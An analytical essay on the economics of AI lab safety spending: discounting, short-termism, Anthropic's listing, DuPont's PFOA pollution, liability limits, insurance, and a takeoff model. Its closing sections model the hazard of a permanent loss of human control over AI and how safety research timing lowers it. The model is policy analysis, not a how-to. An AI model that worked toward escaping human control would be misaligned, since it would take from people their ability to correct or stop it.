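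Stock-market pressure is only one possible cause. Companies typically file for a patent before trials begin, so a long trial leaves fewer years of protected sales, and even a patient company would prefer a short one. The blood-cancer result still suggests that managers would have less reason to put off spending on a safeguard if the lab had an early test of whether it worked and outsiders trusted that test.

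Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2018 that American companies are not too short-term. Critics had said for decades that they were, and he reasoned that if the critics had been right, neglect of the long term should have lowered profits by then. Instead, profits were near record highs. Venture capitalists should also have earned exceptional returns by funding the long-term projects that listed companies passed over, but since about 2000 they mostly had not.

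Kaplan's evidence makes it hard to believe that short-termism destroys a large part of companies' value. But it covers only value to shareholders, so a company that skimped on safeguards and left others to bear the damage would look healthy by both of his measures. His argument is also consistent with the injury study, since a 12 percent difference in injuries could easily be too small to show up in national profits.

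### What a stock-market listing changes

Most of this research concerns listed companies, and some frontier labs are only now joining them. Anthropic filed to list its shares on Nasdaq on October 26, 2026. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2015 study by John Asker and colleagues in which private companies invested more than listed ones, by 3.7 to 6.8 percent of assets.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover pages that profit is not the company's only aim. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty does not require Anthropic to put the mission first, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so people harmed by an unsafe model could not.

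The voting rules give more protection against short-term pressure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are to have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will hold one share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A hostile bidder therefore cannot buy control on the stock market, and outside shareholders cannot replace the board after a bad quarter. In Stein's model, this protection makes it less likely that managers must sell at today's price.

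This protection relies heavily on the founders' own judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complains that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He thinks the company is trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

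Voting control also doesn't remove the need for money. Stein argued that a company that expects to issue new shares has an incentive to make its earnings look better, and that cash reserves weaken that incentive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The cash would carry the company through several disappointing quarters, but the company will need fast-growing revenue or more money from investors to meet its commitments. Some existing shareholders will also sell in the offering, and they gain from a high price that day whatever happens later.

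Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, and a non-profit foundation appoints its board. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation owned about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft about 27 percent. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, on safety and security questions, the directors would consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two, though the directors still decide what the mission requires. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing and might file in the second half of 2026.

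Google DeepMind has belonged to a listed company since 2014. Google's profits mean that DeepMind doesn't have to raise money for each new model, which should reduce the pressure for quarterly results. But Stein warned that a research unit can suffer inside a mature business, because investors infer a lot from the whole company's current earnings and managers may cut the research budget to improve them. Google tried to limit this pressure when it listed in 2004 by refusing to give analysts quarterly forecasts.

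### Patient investors who reward capability

Investors who fund years of heavy AI spending are hardly impatient. Stein thought start-ups were under less pressure because current earnings reveal little about a company whose main product does not exist yet. If investors ignored current earnings entirely, the surcharge in the earlier example would fall from 16 percent to 5 percent. The SEC's proposal gives a similar example of a biotechnology company without revenue, whose investors watch product development instead of earnings, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026).

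The exemption may not last. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic may be close to positive earnings, since Mowshowitz reports that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

Investors who ignore earnings still look for other signs of future value, such as sales growth and the quality of the newest model. Aghion and Stein (2008) modelled a manager who can work on either growth or profit margins and favours growth when the stock market pays more attention to it. At a lab, that would mean favouring early releases and faster training runs over safeguards that delay a launch or use chips. Anthropic's investors seem to watch growth closely. When they learned that its revenue had grown by only 45 percent in three months, prediction markets implied a fall of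 about 4 percent in the company's value. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was that small only because investors already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

The payoff these investors are waiting for also comes from capability. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A patient shareholder has more reason than a short-term trader to pay to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company in eight years. But the same shareholder also wants the company to have the best model then, and can see progress towards that in every release, while progress on safety is much harder to see.

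## How much of a future harm would the company itself pay for?

Companies seldom pay for all the harm they cause, and they often pay many years later. The chemical company DuPont's case is unusually well documented because lawsuits forced it to hand over thousands of internal documents. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) used these documents to work out whether DuPont's decision to keep polluting made financial sense for the company at the time.

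### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont made Teflon, a non-stick coating, using PFOA, a chemical that does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. By 2003 its plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. In the early 1980s DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the plant's neighbours. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found PFOA in it.

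That May, senior DuPont executives met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They expected the legal and medical departments to favour stopping, but they carried on, and the company roughly doubled production.

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, while giving up PFOA would have put yearly profits of $100 million to $200 million at risk. Shapira and Zingales estimate the present value of the incinerator's cost at $18.8 million and the harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours at $369 million, excluding environmental damage. If the incinerator had removed most of the pollution, as DuPont executives later suggested in court, its benefit to society would have been many times its cost.

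It was worth much less to DuPont. The company paid about $474 million in 2005 for a class action, a health study, medical monitoring and a fine, and another $670 million in 2017 to settle 3,500 lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales discounted these sums at 9.8 percent, the rate on short-term government debt in 1984, and found that they were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. Avoiding that loss would have cost $18.8 million, so by their calculation, DuPont's shareholders gained from the decision to pollute as long as the chance of having to pay was below 19 percent.

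In the longer version, Shapira and Zingales mistakenly equate $1 billion paid in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. Discounted at 9.8 percent, it would have been worth only about $46 million. Their total is still right, because DuPont paid about two fifths of the money in 2005.

### Did the executives expect to get away with it?

The papers contain no estimate of the chance that DuPont would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have looked small, because the lawsuits succeeded only because of several lucky events. A farming family whose cattle had died found an expert lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. DuPont's staff wrote frank emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400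 each for a blood sample and an interview, which produced a health study of about 65,000 people. If each event had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

This argument probably underestimates the chance of detection. Almost any chain of events looks improbable if you multiply the probabilities of its steps afterwards, and the truth could have come out in other ways. DuPont's supplier, 3M, announced that it was giving up PFOA after one of its employees had reported concerns to the regulator.

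Better evidence comes from a 1991 amnesty, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have thought that most companies that hid risks were not being caught.

The executives may also have underestimated the harm. The meeting memo records a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that DuPont's leaders consciously chose to hurt people. Their calculation shows that polluting could be profitable, but it doesn't show that the executives polluted because they had calculated this themselves.

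### What if DuPont had paid sooner?

The 19 percent threshold depends heavily on the discount rate and the delay before payment. The table gives recalculated thresholds based on the payments DuPont made, with the incinerator's cost fixed at $18.8 million.

| Discount rate | Present value of the payments in 1984 | Incinerator pays if the chance of having to pay is above | Same, with payments 10 years earlier | Same, with payments 20 years earlier |
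|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $304m | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| 7% | $186m | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 9.8% | $97m | 19% | 8% | 3% |
| 13.5% | $43m | 43% | 12% | 3% |
| 17.1% | $21m | 90% | 19% | 4% |

Given the actual delay before DuPont paid, the discount rate matters a great deal. At 17.1 percent, the rate that Shapira and Zingales applied to Teflon's profits, DuPont should have refused the incinerator unless its chance of having to pay was at least 90 percent. Discounting the incinerator's running costs at the same rate would lower that threshold to about 40 percent. If DuPont had paid 20 years earlier, the threshold would have been between 2 and 4 percent at every rate in the table.

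The 9.8 percent rate is questionable because it is what the government paid to borrow for three months. A long-term rate better suits payments that lay decades ahead, and ten-year government debt paid 13.5 percent in May 1984. The temptation to pollute may therefore have been stronger than the 19 percent figure suggests.

Shapira and Zingales counted DuPont's payments only up to 2017, and the full bill may be much larger. But later payments would lower the threshold only slightly. An additional $1 billion paid in 2024 would have been worth only $24 million in 1984, which would reduce the threshold from 19 to about 16 percent.

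Discounting only partly explains why polluting could be profitable. If DuPont had been certain to pay its neighbours for the full harm as it occurred, the incinerator would have saved the company up to $369 million. With a 10 percent chance of paying in full and on time, the saving would have been up to $37 million, still twice the incinerator's cost. With a 10 percent chance of paying the amount DuPont actually paid, when it actually paid it, the saving would have been under $10 million. With a 3 percent chance of paying, even full and prompt payment would not have justified the incinerator. Late payment therefore matters most when the company has a moderate chance of having to pay.

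### A company cannot lose more than it owns

DuPont could afford its bill, but a company that could cause more damage than it can pay for has a further reason to neglect safeguards. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in damage, but the utility would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 million, so it has no financial reason to care about the rest.

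In Shavell's model, a company that does not mind risk chooses the level of care that minimizes its total expected cost:

x + P(x) × min(H, A)

Suppose a company with assets A spends x on care to prevent an accident that would cause harm H. The probability of the accident, P(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimizes x + P(x) × H, and the company will choose that level if it can pay for the whole harm. When A is smaller than H, each extra dollar of care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends too little. If its assets are small enough, it spends nothing on care.

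The $100 million safeguard, which lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm from 5 to 3 percent, would save the lab $200 million in expectation if the lab had to pay for the whole harm. If the lab can lose at most $4 billion, the safeguard saves it only 2 percent of that, or $80 million, so the lab would refuse to buy it even if the harm were due tomorrow. The safeguard would be worth buying only if the lab had at least $5 billion to lose, or more if the harm lay further in the future.

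This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, and Shavell showed that this gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a court would treat the $100 million safeguard as part of reasonable care. A lab without it faces a 5 percent chance of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. A lab that buys it owes nothing even if the harm happens. The safeguard therefore saves the lab $200 million instead of $80 million, and the lab buys it unless the harm is so far away that discounting reduces the saving below $100 million. Before discounting, $2 billion of assets would be enough to justify the purchase under this rule.

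Negligence works well only if the court knows what reasonable care requires. Judges can look at what other labs do, but if none of them has bought a new safeguard, a lab that also goes without it may look careful enough. The negligence rule therefore helps most with safeguards that are already common and easy to check.

### When does the limit matter for a trillion-dollar lab?

A large frontier lab has far more than $4 billion to lose. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic could go public valued at more than $1 trillion. A $10 billion harm would be about 1 percent of that, so the limit would not affect the decision to buy the $100 million safeguard.

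Shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth, but this limit matters only when a catastrophe does more damage than that. Suppose an AI-assisted attack did $5 trillion of damage and wiped out a lab worth $1 trillion. The lab's shareholders would bear at most a fifth of the loss. If the danger were immediate, they would still want to buy a $100 million safeguard that lowered the chance of the attack by 1 in 10,000. Society would want it even if it lowered the chance by only 1 in 50,000. A trillion-dollar lab therefore has good financial reasons to buy any safeguard that clearly reduces the chance of a catastrophe. It will neglect safeguards that reduce the chance only a little, even though a very large harm can make these worth buying for society.

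A lab with a high share price may still be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster, because most of its value comes from sales that investors expect in later years, and much of that value could vanish on the day of the disaster. Shareholders would bear that loss, so it counts as a private loss and gives the lab a reason to be careful, but none of the lost value would go to victims.

Companies can also lower the limit on what they would pay. Shapira and Zingales point out that a company can drag out lawsuits while paying large dividends to shareholders, which leaves less for victims. DuPont moved the business responsible for PFOA into a separate company, Chemours, shortly before losing the first test case over the chemical. The judge made clear that this would not necessarily protect DuPont from liability, and avoiding liability may not have been DuPont's main motive.

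### Proving who caused the harm

Victims also have to prove that the company caused their injury. An independent science panel took until 2012 to link PFOA to six diseases, and DuPont paid most of the victims only after that. DuPont had agreed in the earlier settlement to accept the panel's conclusions about these links, so victims did not have to argue the science again in every case.

Without such an agreement, victims may lose even with good evidence. American civil courts generally require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Exposure to PFOA roughly doubled the risk of kidney cancer, so about half of the cases among exposed people would have occurred anyway. It raised the risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy by 20 to 30 percent, so it caused only about one in five of those cases among exposed women. No individual woman could show from that figure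 alone that PFOA probably caused hers, though it had certainly harmed many women.

AI companies will also benefit from the difficulty of proving who caused a harm when it has several causes. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers may have used two labs' models, ordinary hacking tools and a password that an employee gave away. Each lab can blame the criminal, the hospital or the other lab. If a lab that could pay the full $10 billion thinks victims would have a 40 percent chance of proving their case, its expected saving from the $100 million safeguard falls from $200 million to $80 million, the same as if it could lose only $4 billion.

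Other AI harms are easier to trace than pollution, because a conversation with a chatbot leaves a written record. Companies can also end up paying for them much sooner. Anthropic downloaded pirated books in 2021 and 2022 and agreed in 2025 to pay their authors $1.5 billion. At a 15 percent discount rate, a four-year delay cuts the present value of a payment by 43 percent, while DuPont's 33-year delay would cut it by 99 percent.

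### Does a bad reputation cost enough?

A company can suffer without losing in court if customers, employees or investors turn against it. Shapira and Zingales say this deters pollution only if someone discovers the pollution and spreads the news, and people who deal with the company believe the news and care enough to act. DuPont's neighbours learned of PFOA only after about fifty years. Even then, some of them shunned the family that had sued, because DuPont was the area's largest employer.

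The people at DuPont who made the decision risked little damage to their own careers. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives named in DuPont's papers and found that journalists had linked only one, the chief medical officer, to the scandal. Of the 29 people on the board in 1984, 19 had died or retired by the time the national press took an interest in 2003. An AI executive who expects a harm within two or three years has more reason to worry, because most of the people who approved the model will still be working.

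Reputation adds to a lab's private loss mainly when the lab harms its paying customers. Shapira and Zingales cite research showing that companies lose more business when they wrong customers or others they have contracts with than when they harm outsiders. A lab that leaks its customers' documents gives them a reason to leave, and a company's shares sometimes fall after a data breach. Customers have much less reason to leave a lab whose model helped someone attack a stranger, provided the model still works well for them.

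### Why insurance does not fill the gap

Insurance could make a lab take account of harms larger than its assets. Suppose a lab that can lose only $4 billion bought full cover against the $10 billion harm. With a 5 percent chance of disaster, a fair premium would be $500 million. If the insurer could check that the lab had installed the $100 million safeguard, the premium would fall to $300 million. The lab would immediately save $200 million on its premium, so it would buy the safeguard.

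Shavell's model also explains why the lab would not buy such a policy voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose 5 percent of $4 billion, or $200 million. The other $300 million of the premium would pay for damage that victims would otherwise bear. Governments can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum of assets, which Shavell discusses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

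An insurance premium can also weaken the effect of discounting. If a policy covers damage done this year, even when the victims sue decades later, the insurer has to charge for those lawsuits now. If an insurer had known about DuPont's PFOA pollution and priced it correctly, DuPont would have paid for it in 1984. But a lab with a one-year policy does not pay today for harm that a future model might do in ten years.

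Insurance may make a company less careful if the insurer cannot observe how much care it takes. In Shavell's example, an insured utility has less reason to train its nuclear operators if the insurer cannot tell how well it trains them. This is a serious problem with AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how the customers supervise them, or whether the promised controls exist. Insurers also have few past losses to estimate future ones from, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

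An insurer that can check safeguards may have a stronger reason to pay for them than any one customer does. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has little financial reason to care about those houses, but a company that insures the whole street benefits when any of them is protected. An insurer of many businesses that depend on the same AI model would have a similar interest in making the model safe.

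Insurers have mostly reacted to AI by limiting coverage. In 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. In 2026 more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April, according to a news report that CSIS cites. Most existing policies still cover AI, but CSIS expects exclusions to spread as companies renew their policies. A few specialist insurers explicitly cover AI risks, but for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

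These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they could also increase what the labs pay. A hospital that cannot insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may insist that the lab promise to pay for them. Anthropic has already given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. But CSIS notes that AI suppliers' contracts often cap their liability, which leaves their customers with the remaining risk.

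The labs have little insurance for their size. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, which would pay for 3 percent of a $10 billion harm. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, and Semafor reported that the company would pay some of it from its own funds. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that one insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

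An uninsured lab that can afford the damage it might cause still has a good reason to prevent it, because it would have to pay for that damage itself. The lack of insurance matters most for catastrophes that would cost more than the lab is worth, because no insurer is charging the lab for the part it could not pay.

### What the lawsuits have established

Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States increased more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures that CSIS cites. They have shown that a lab may have to pay large sums, but they have resolved little about who is liable when an AI system causes physical harm or helps a criminal.

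Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the largest payment CSIS mentions. It is about 0.15 percent of a trillion-dollar company's value, but fifteen times the cost of the $100 million safeguard. The money compensates authors for the use of their books, so it isn't evidence about liability for accidents or attacks. A settlement also sets no legal precedent.

Lawsuits over users' deaths bear more directly on how much AI companies would pay for future harms. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. In a similar suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the mother of a dead teenager could pursue a claim that the app was a defective product. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it was responsible.

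Government investigations may add to the labs' costs, even if they never lead to a fine. A coalition of state attorneys general opened an inquiry into OpenAI in June 2026, and Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded information from the company.

None of these cases concerns a harm on the scale of the $10 billion example. To estimate its private loss from such a harm, a lab has to guess how courts would divide the blame among the lab, its customer and the person who misused the model. If its lawyers think the lab would probably win, it will see little financial reason to buy the safeguard. A court ruling against another lab could suddenly change that estimate, even if the danger and the discount rate stayed the same.

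### Wouldn't the owners suffer too?

If AI killed everyone, it would kill a lab's owners and staff, along with their families, so they have a strong reason to prevent it whatever the law says. Some of them take the danger seriously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan.

Self-interest can justify a lot of spending on safety. Suppose a lab's staff and main owners number 10,000, and each has three close relatives. At $10 million a life, the lives of these 40,000 people are worth $400 billion, and the owners would also lose a company worth $1 trillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth $14 billion to the group as a whole. If a lab refuses a cheap safeguard that would clearly lower the risk this much, it probably doubts that the safeguard works or expects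 a competitor to cause the disaster anyway.

Yet the group's $1.4 trillion is only about 0.002 percent of the $80 quadrillion that eight billion deaths would cost by the same measure. A $100 million safeguard would benefit the group if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 14,000, while a reduction of 1 in 800 million would be enough for humanity as a whole. A dollar value of life is a crude measure on this scale, but the ratio between these figures depends mostly on how few people work at a lab.

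Concern for other people could narrow this gap much more than self-preservation does. If the group valued a stranger's life at even a thousandth of their own, everyone else's deaths would count for $80 trillion, more than fifty times the group's own losses. The weight a lab's leaders give to strangers therefore matters more than whether they fear for themselves.

Self-preservation also gives a lab almost no reason to prevent smaller disasters. If an attack caused $1 trillion of harm spread evenly over the world's population, the 40,000 people connected to the lab would bear about $5 million of it. The lab's financial incentive to prevent such an attack comes almost entirely from what courts, regulators and customers would make it pay.

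## What changes when the danger grows with the AI's capability?

Ordinary discounting makes a distant harm count for less, but it doesn't account for changes in the size of the harm. Harm from AI may grow a great deal, because a more capable model can do more damage and companies are likely to give it more to do. A safeguard that would prevent $1 million of harm this year could prevent far more in five years, if it still works by then.

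### Growth, discounting and obsolescence

Call the expected harm that a safeguard could prevent in a year the exposure. If exposure grows at a steady rate g, it will be e^(gt) times as large in t years. Meanwhile the safeguard ages. A filter trained on today's jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions, will miss some of next year's. If the safeguard becomes obsolete at rate d, it keeps only e^(−dt) of its effect. The company then discounts whatever harm the safeguard still prevents by e^(−rt). Multiplying the three factors gives the weight that the company should put on harm in year t, compared with harm today:

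weight = e^((g − r − d)t)

The rates here compound continuously, so a yearly discount rate of 15 percent corresponds to an r of about 0.14. If g is larger than r + d, the weight rises with time, and the company should care more about later harm than harm today. The table gives the weights at a 15 percent discount rate.

| Exposure | Safeguard | Weight on harm in 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
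| Constant | Keeps its full effect | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Doubles every year | Keeps its full effect | 1.74 | 3.02 | 15.9 |
| Doubles every year | Loses half its effect every 3 years | 1.38 | 1.91 | 5.0 |
| Doubles every year | Loses half its effect every year | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Doubles every year | Loses half its effect every 6 months | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Fast growth in the danger can outweigh a high discount rate. Suppose the danger doubles every year and a safeguard stays fully effective. Even at the 31 percent return that venture capitalists require, its protection in year five would deserve about 8 times the weight of its protection today. But if the safeguard loses half its effect every year, that cancels the growth, and the company is back to ordinary discounting. If the safeguard loses half its effect every six months, it is nearly worthless after five years.

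Slower growth can also change a decision. The $100 million safeguard, which lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by 2 percentage points, is worth $49 million if the harm is ten years away and the discount rate is 15 percent. If the harm grows by 10 percent a year, the safeguard is worth $128 million and the lab should buy it. If the safeguard also loses 10 percent of its effect each year, its value falls to $45 million.

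Growth in the danger (g) offsets the discount rate (r) in the formula, so expecting growth has the same effect as using a lower discount rate. A lab that discounts at 15 percent and expects 10 percent growth gives future harm the same weight as a lab that discounts at 4.5 percent and expects no growth.

Growth in a lab's exposure is limited because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent and the lab's own loss stops growing with the harm once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. Beyond that point, the lab's g depends on how fast the company's value and the probability of the harm grow, while the harm to everyone else may still grow much faster.

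### Waiting to find out

If a safeguard bought today will be partly obsolete when the danger comes, a lab might do better to buy one later. It may also learn in the meantime whether it needs one.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* that a company can gain by postponing an investment even when its net present value is positive. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10 percent discount rate, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, because the company avoids the loss it would take if it built and the price fell.

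The same reasoning applies to a lab with a new model that may be dangerous. Suppose the lab discounts at 15 percent, the chance of danger is 50 percent, and the lab will learn in a year whether the model is dangerous. A safeguard costs $100 million. If the model is dangerous, the safeguard would prevent $260 million of harm in year two, all of which the lab would otherwise pay for.

Buying now costs the lab $100 million and saves an expected $98 million in present value, a net loss of about $2 million. With a plan to wait, the lab spends the $100 million only if the model turns out to be dangerous, and that plan is worth about $55 million today.

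Waiting leaves the lab exposed during year one, however. Let X be the harm that the safeguard would prevent in that year if the model is dangerous. Buying now costs $100 million, while waiting has an expected cost of only $43.5 million in present value, so buying now has to prevent at least $56.5 million more. In general, buying now is better only if

X > C × ((1 + r)/p − 1)

where C is the safeguard's cost, p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and r is now the ordinary yearly rate. In the example, X must be more than $130 million. If it were $50 million, buying now would pass the NPV rule with $20 million to spare, but waiting would still be worth $55 million.

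Discounting accounts for only a small part of the $130 million. With a discount rate of zero, the figure would still be $100 million, because the lab would gain from learning before it spends. If the lab learned nothing during the year, it would gain only from paying later, and it should buy now if X were more than $30 million. A patient lab may therefore put off a safeguard because it expects to know more soon.

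### When harm cannot be undone

The case for waiting assumes that the lab can still prevent most of the harm later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied decisions that can cause irreversible harm, such as whether to develop a natural area. A planner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but cannot restore it after developing it. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be more willing to preserve the area than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

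Some AI harms are permanent in this way. If thieves copy a model, the lab cannot get the copy back. Suppose a theft in year one would cost the lab $30 million every year from then on, and nothing the lab bought later could stop the losses. At a 15 percent discount rate, those losses are worth $230 million in year one, so the lab should buy the safeguard now. If a later safeguard could stop the losses, only the first $30 million would count towards X, and the lab should wait.

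A lab usually can't recover money spent on a safeguard, just as it can't undo some kinds of damage, so irreversibility can favour either buying now or waiting. It favours buying now when the damage would last longer than the lab would take to learn about the danger.

A lab can also avoid both risks by delaying the model's release until it knows more. In the example, waiting a year is better than buying the safeguard immediately if the delay would lose the lab less than $65 million in profit, which is a small sum for a large frontier lab. Labs sometimes accept the lost profit anyway. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

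### Safeguards that wait for a threshold

The labs' "if-then" commitments put off expensive safeguards until a model reaches a set level of capability. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, listed the safeguards each level would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. It left the requirements for the highest levels largely undefined until it knew more about what such models could do. Waiting lets a lab avoid spending on safeguards that it may never need or that may be obsolete by the time it needs them.

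Such a policy works only if the lab can tell when a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) found this much harder than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

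A lab in this position gains little by waiting. In the worked example, it should buy the safeguard if doing so would prevent more than $30 million of harm in the first year, rather than more than $130 million. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the company said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. METR, an independent evaluation group, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the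 company's early-warning threshold.

One remedy is to act on forecasts. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Acting on forecasts gives a lab more time to prepare but makes it more likely to pay for safeguards too early.

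Labs can also build safeguards before they need them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic finished it in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target, partly to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could imitate.

### A model of an AI takeoff

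How much time a lab has to prepare depends on how fast the danger grows. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a period of extremely fast growth that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if nobody slows down.

In the model, a lab's total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of it for research that makes models more capable, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. More capable models also speed up the research that produces their successors. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, with this hazard:

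λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The hazard, λ, is the chance of catastrophe per month if it has not happened yet. h is the danger of using the current model for a month, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and v is how fast capability is rising. Both h and k depend on how capable the model already is. The lab's stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers every later hazard by the same proportion. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes about 8 percent of all later hazard.

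Putting more computing power into safety research increases S, but with diminishing returns. Half of the usual learning comes from studying the models the lab already runs, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. A lab that moved all its computing power into safety would use 20 times as much for safety as before but learn only 2.7 times as fast.

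According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month at full speed. A constant hazard of 1.20 would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. On average the hazard grows about 40-fold a year, so g in the formula for weighting future harm is 3.7, while r is 0.14. Discounting and obsolescence together could cancel that growth only if a safeguard lost about 97 percent of its effect every year.

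Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, after capability has passed the halfway point. A lab that waited until then to start on a safeguard that takes four months to build would finish after the takeoff ended.

### Why safety research should come early

Gan then asks how a regulator should divide the computing power if customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, so all the computing power for extra safety research is taken from serving customers, and no new model is delayed.

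| How the lab divides its total computing power | Chance of catastrophe if it is 75% at full speed | If it is 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% for safety throughout | 75% | 25% |
| About 15% for safety throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Over a third for safety at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51% | 14% |

The last two rows cost customers the same, so the difference between them comes entirely from timing. In the best schedule Gan found, the lab does most of its extra safety research near the start.

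Early safety research is better partly because it protects against more of the danger. Knowledge gained in the first month lowers the hazard in all the months that follow, while knowledge gained in the last month comes after most of the danger has passed. Early research also costs customers less. The lab has less computing power at the start and its models are weaker, so each percentage point that it takes from customers deprives them of less. If safety research stays equally productive throughout, the ratio of safety computing power to customer computing power changes at the rate

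2r − G − 2λ/A − q

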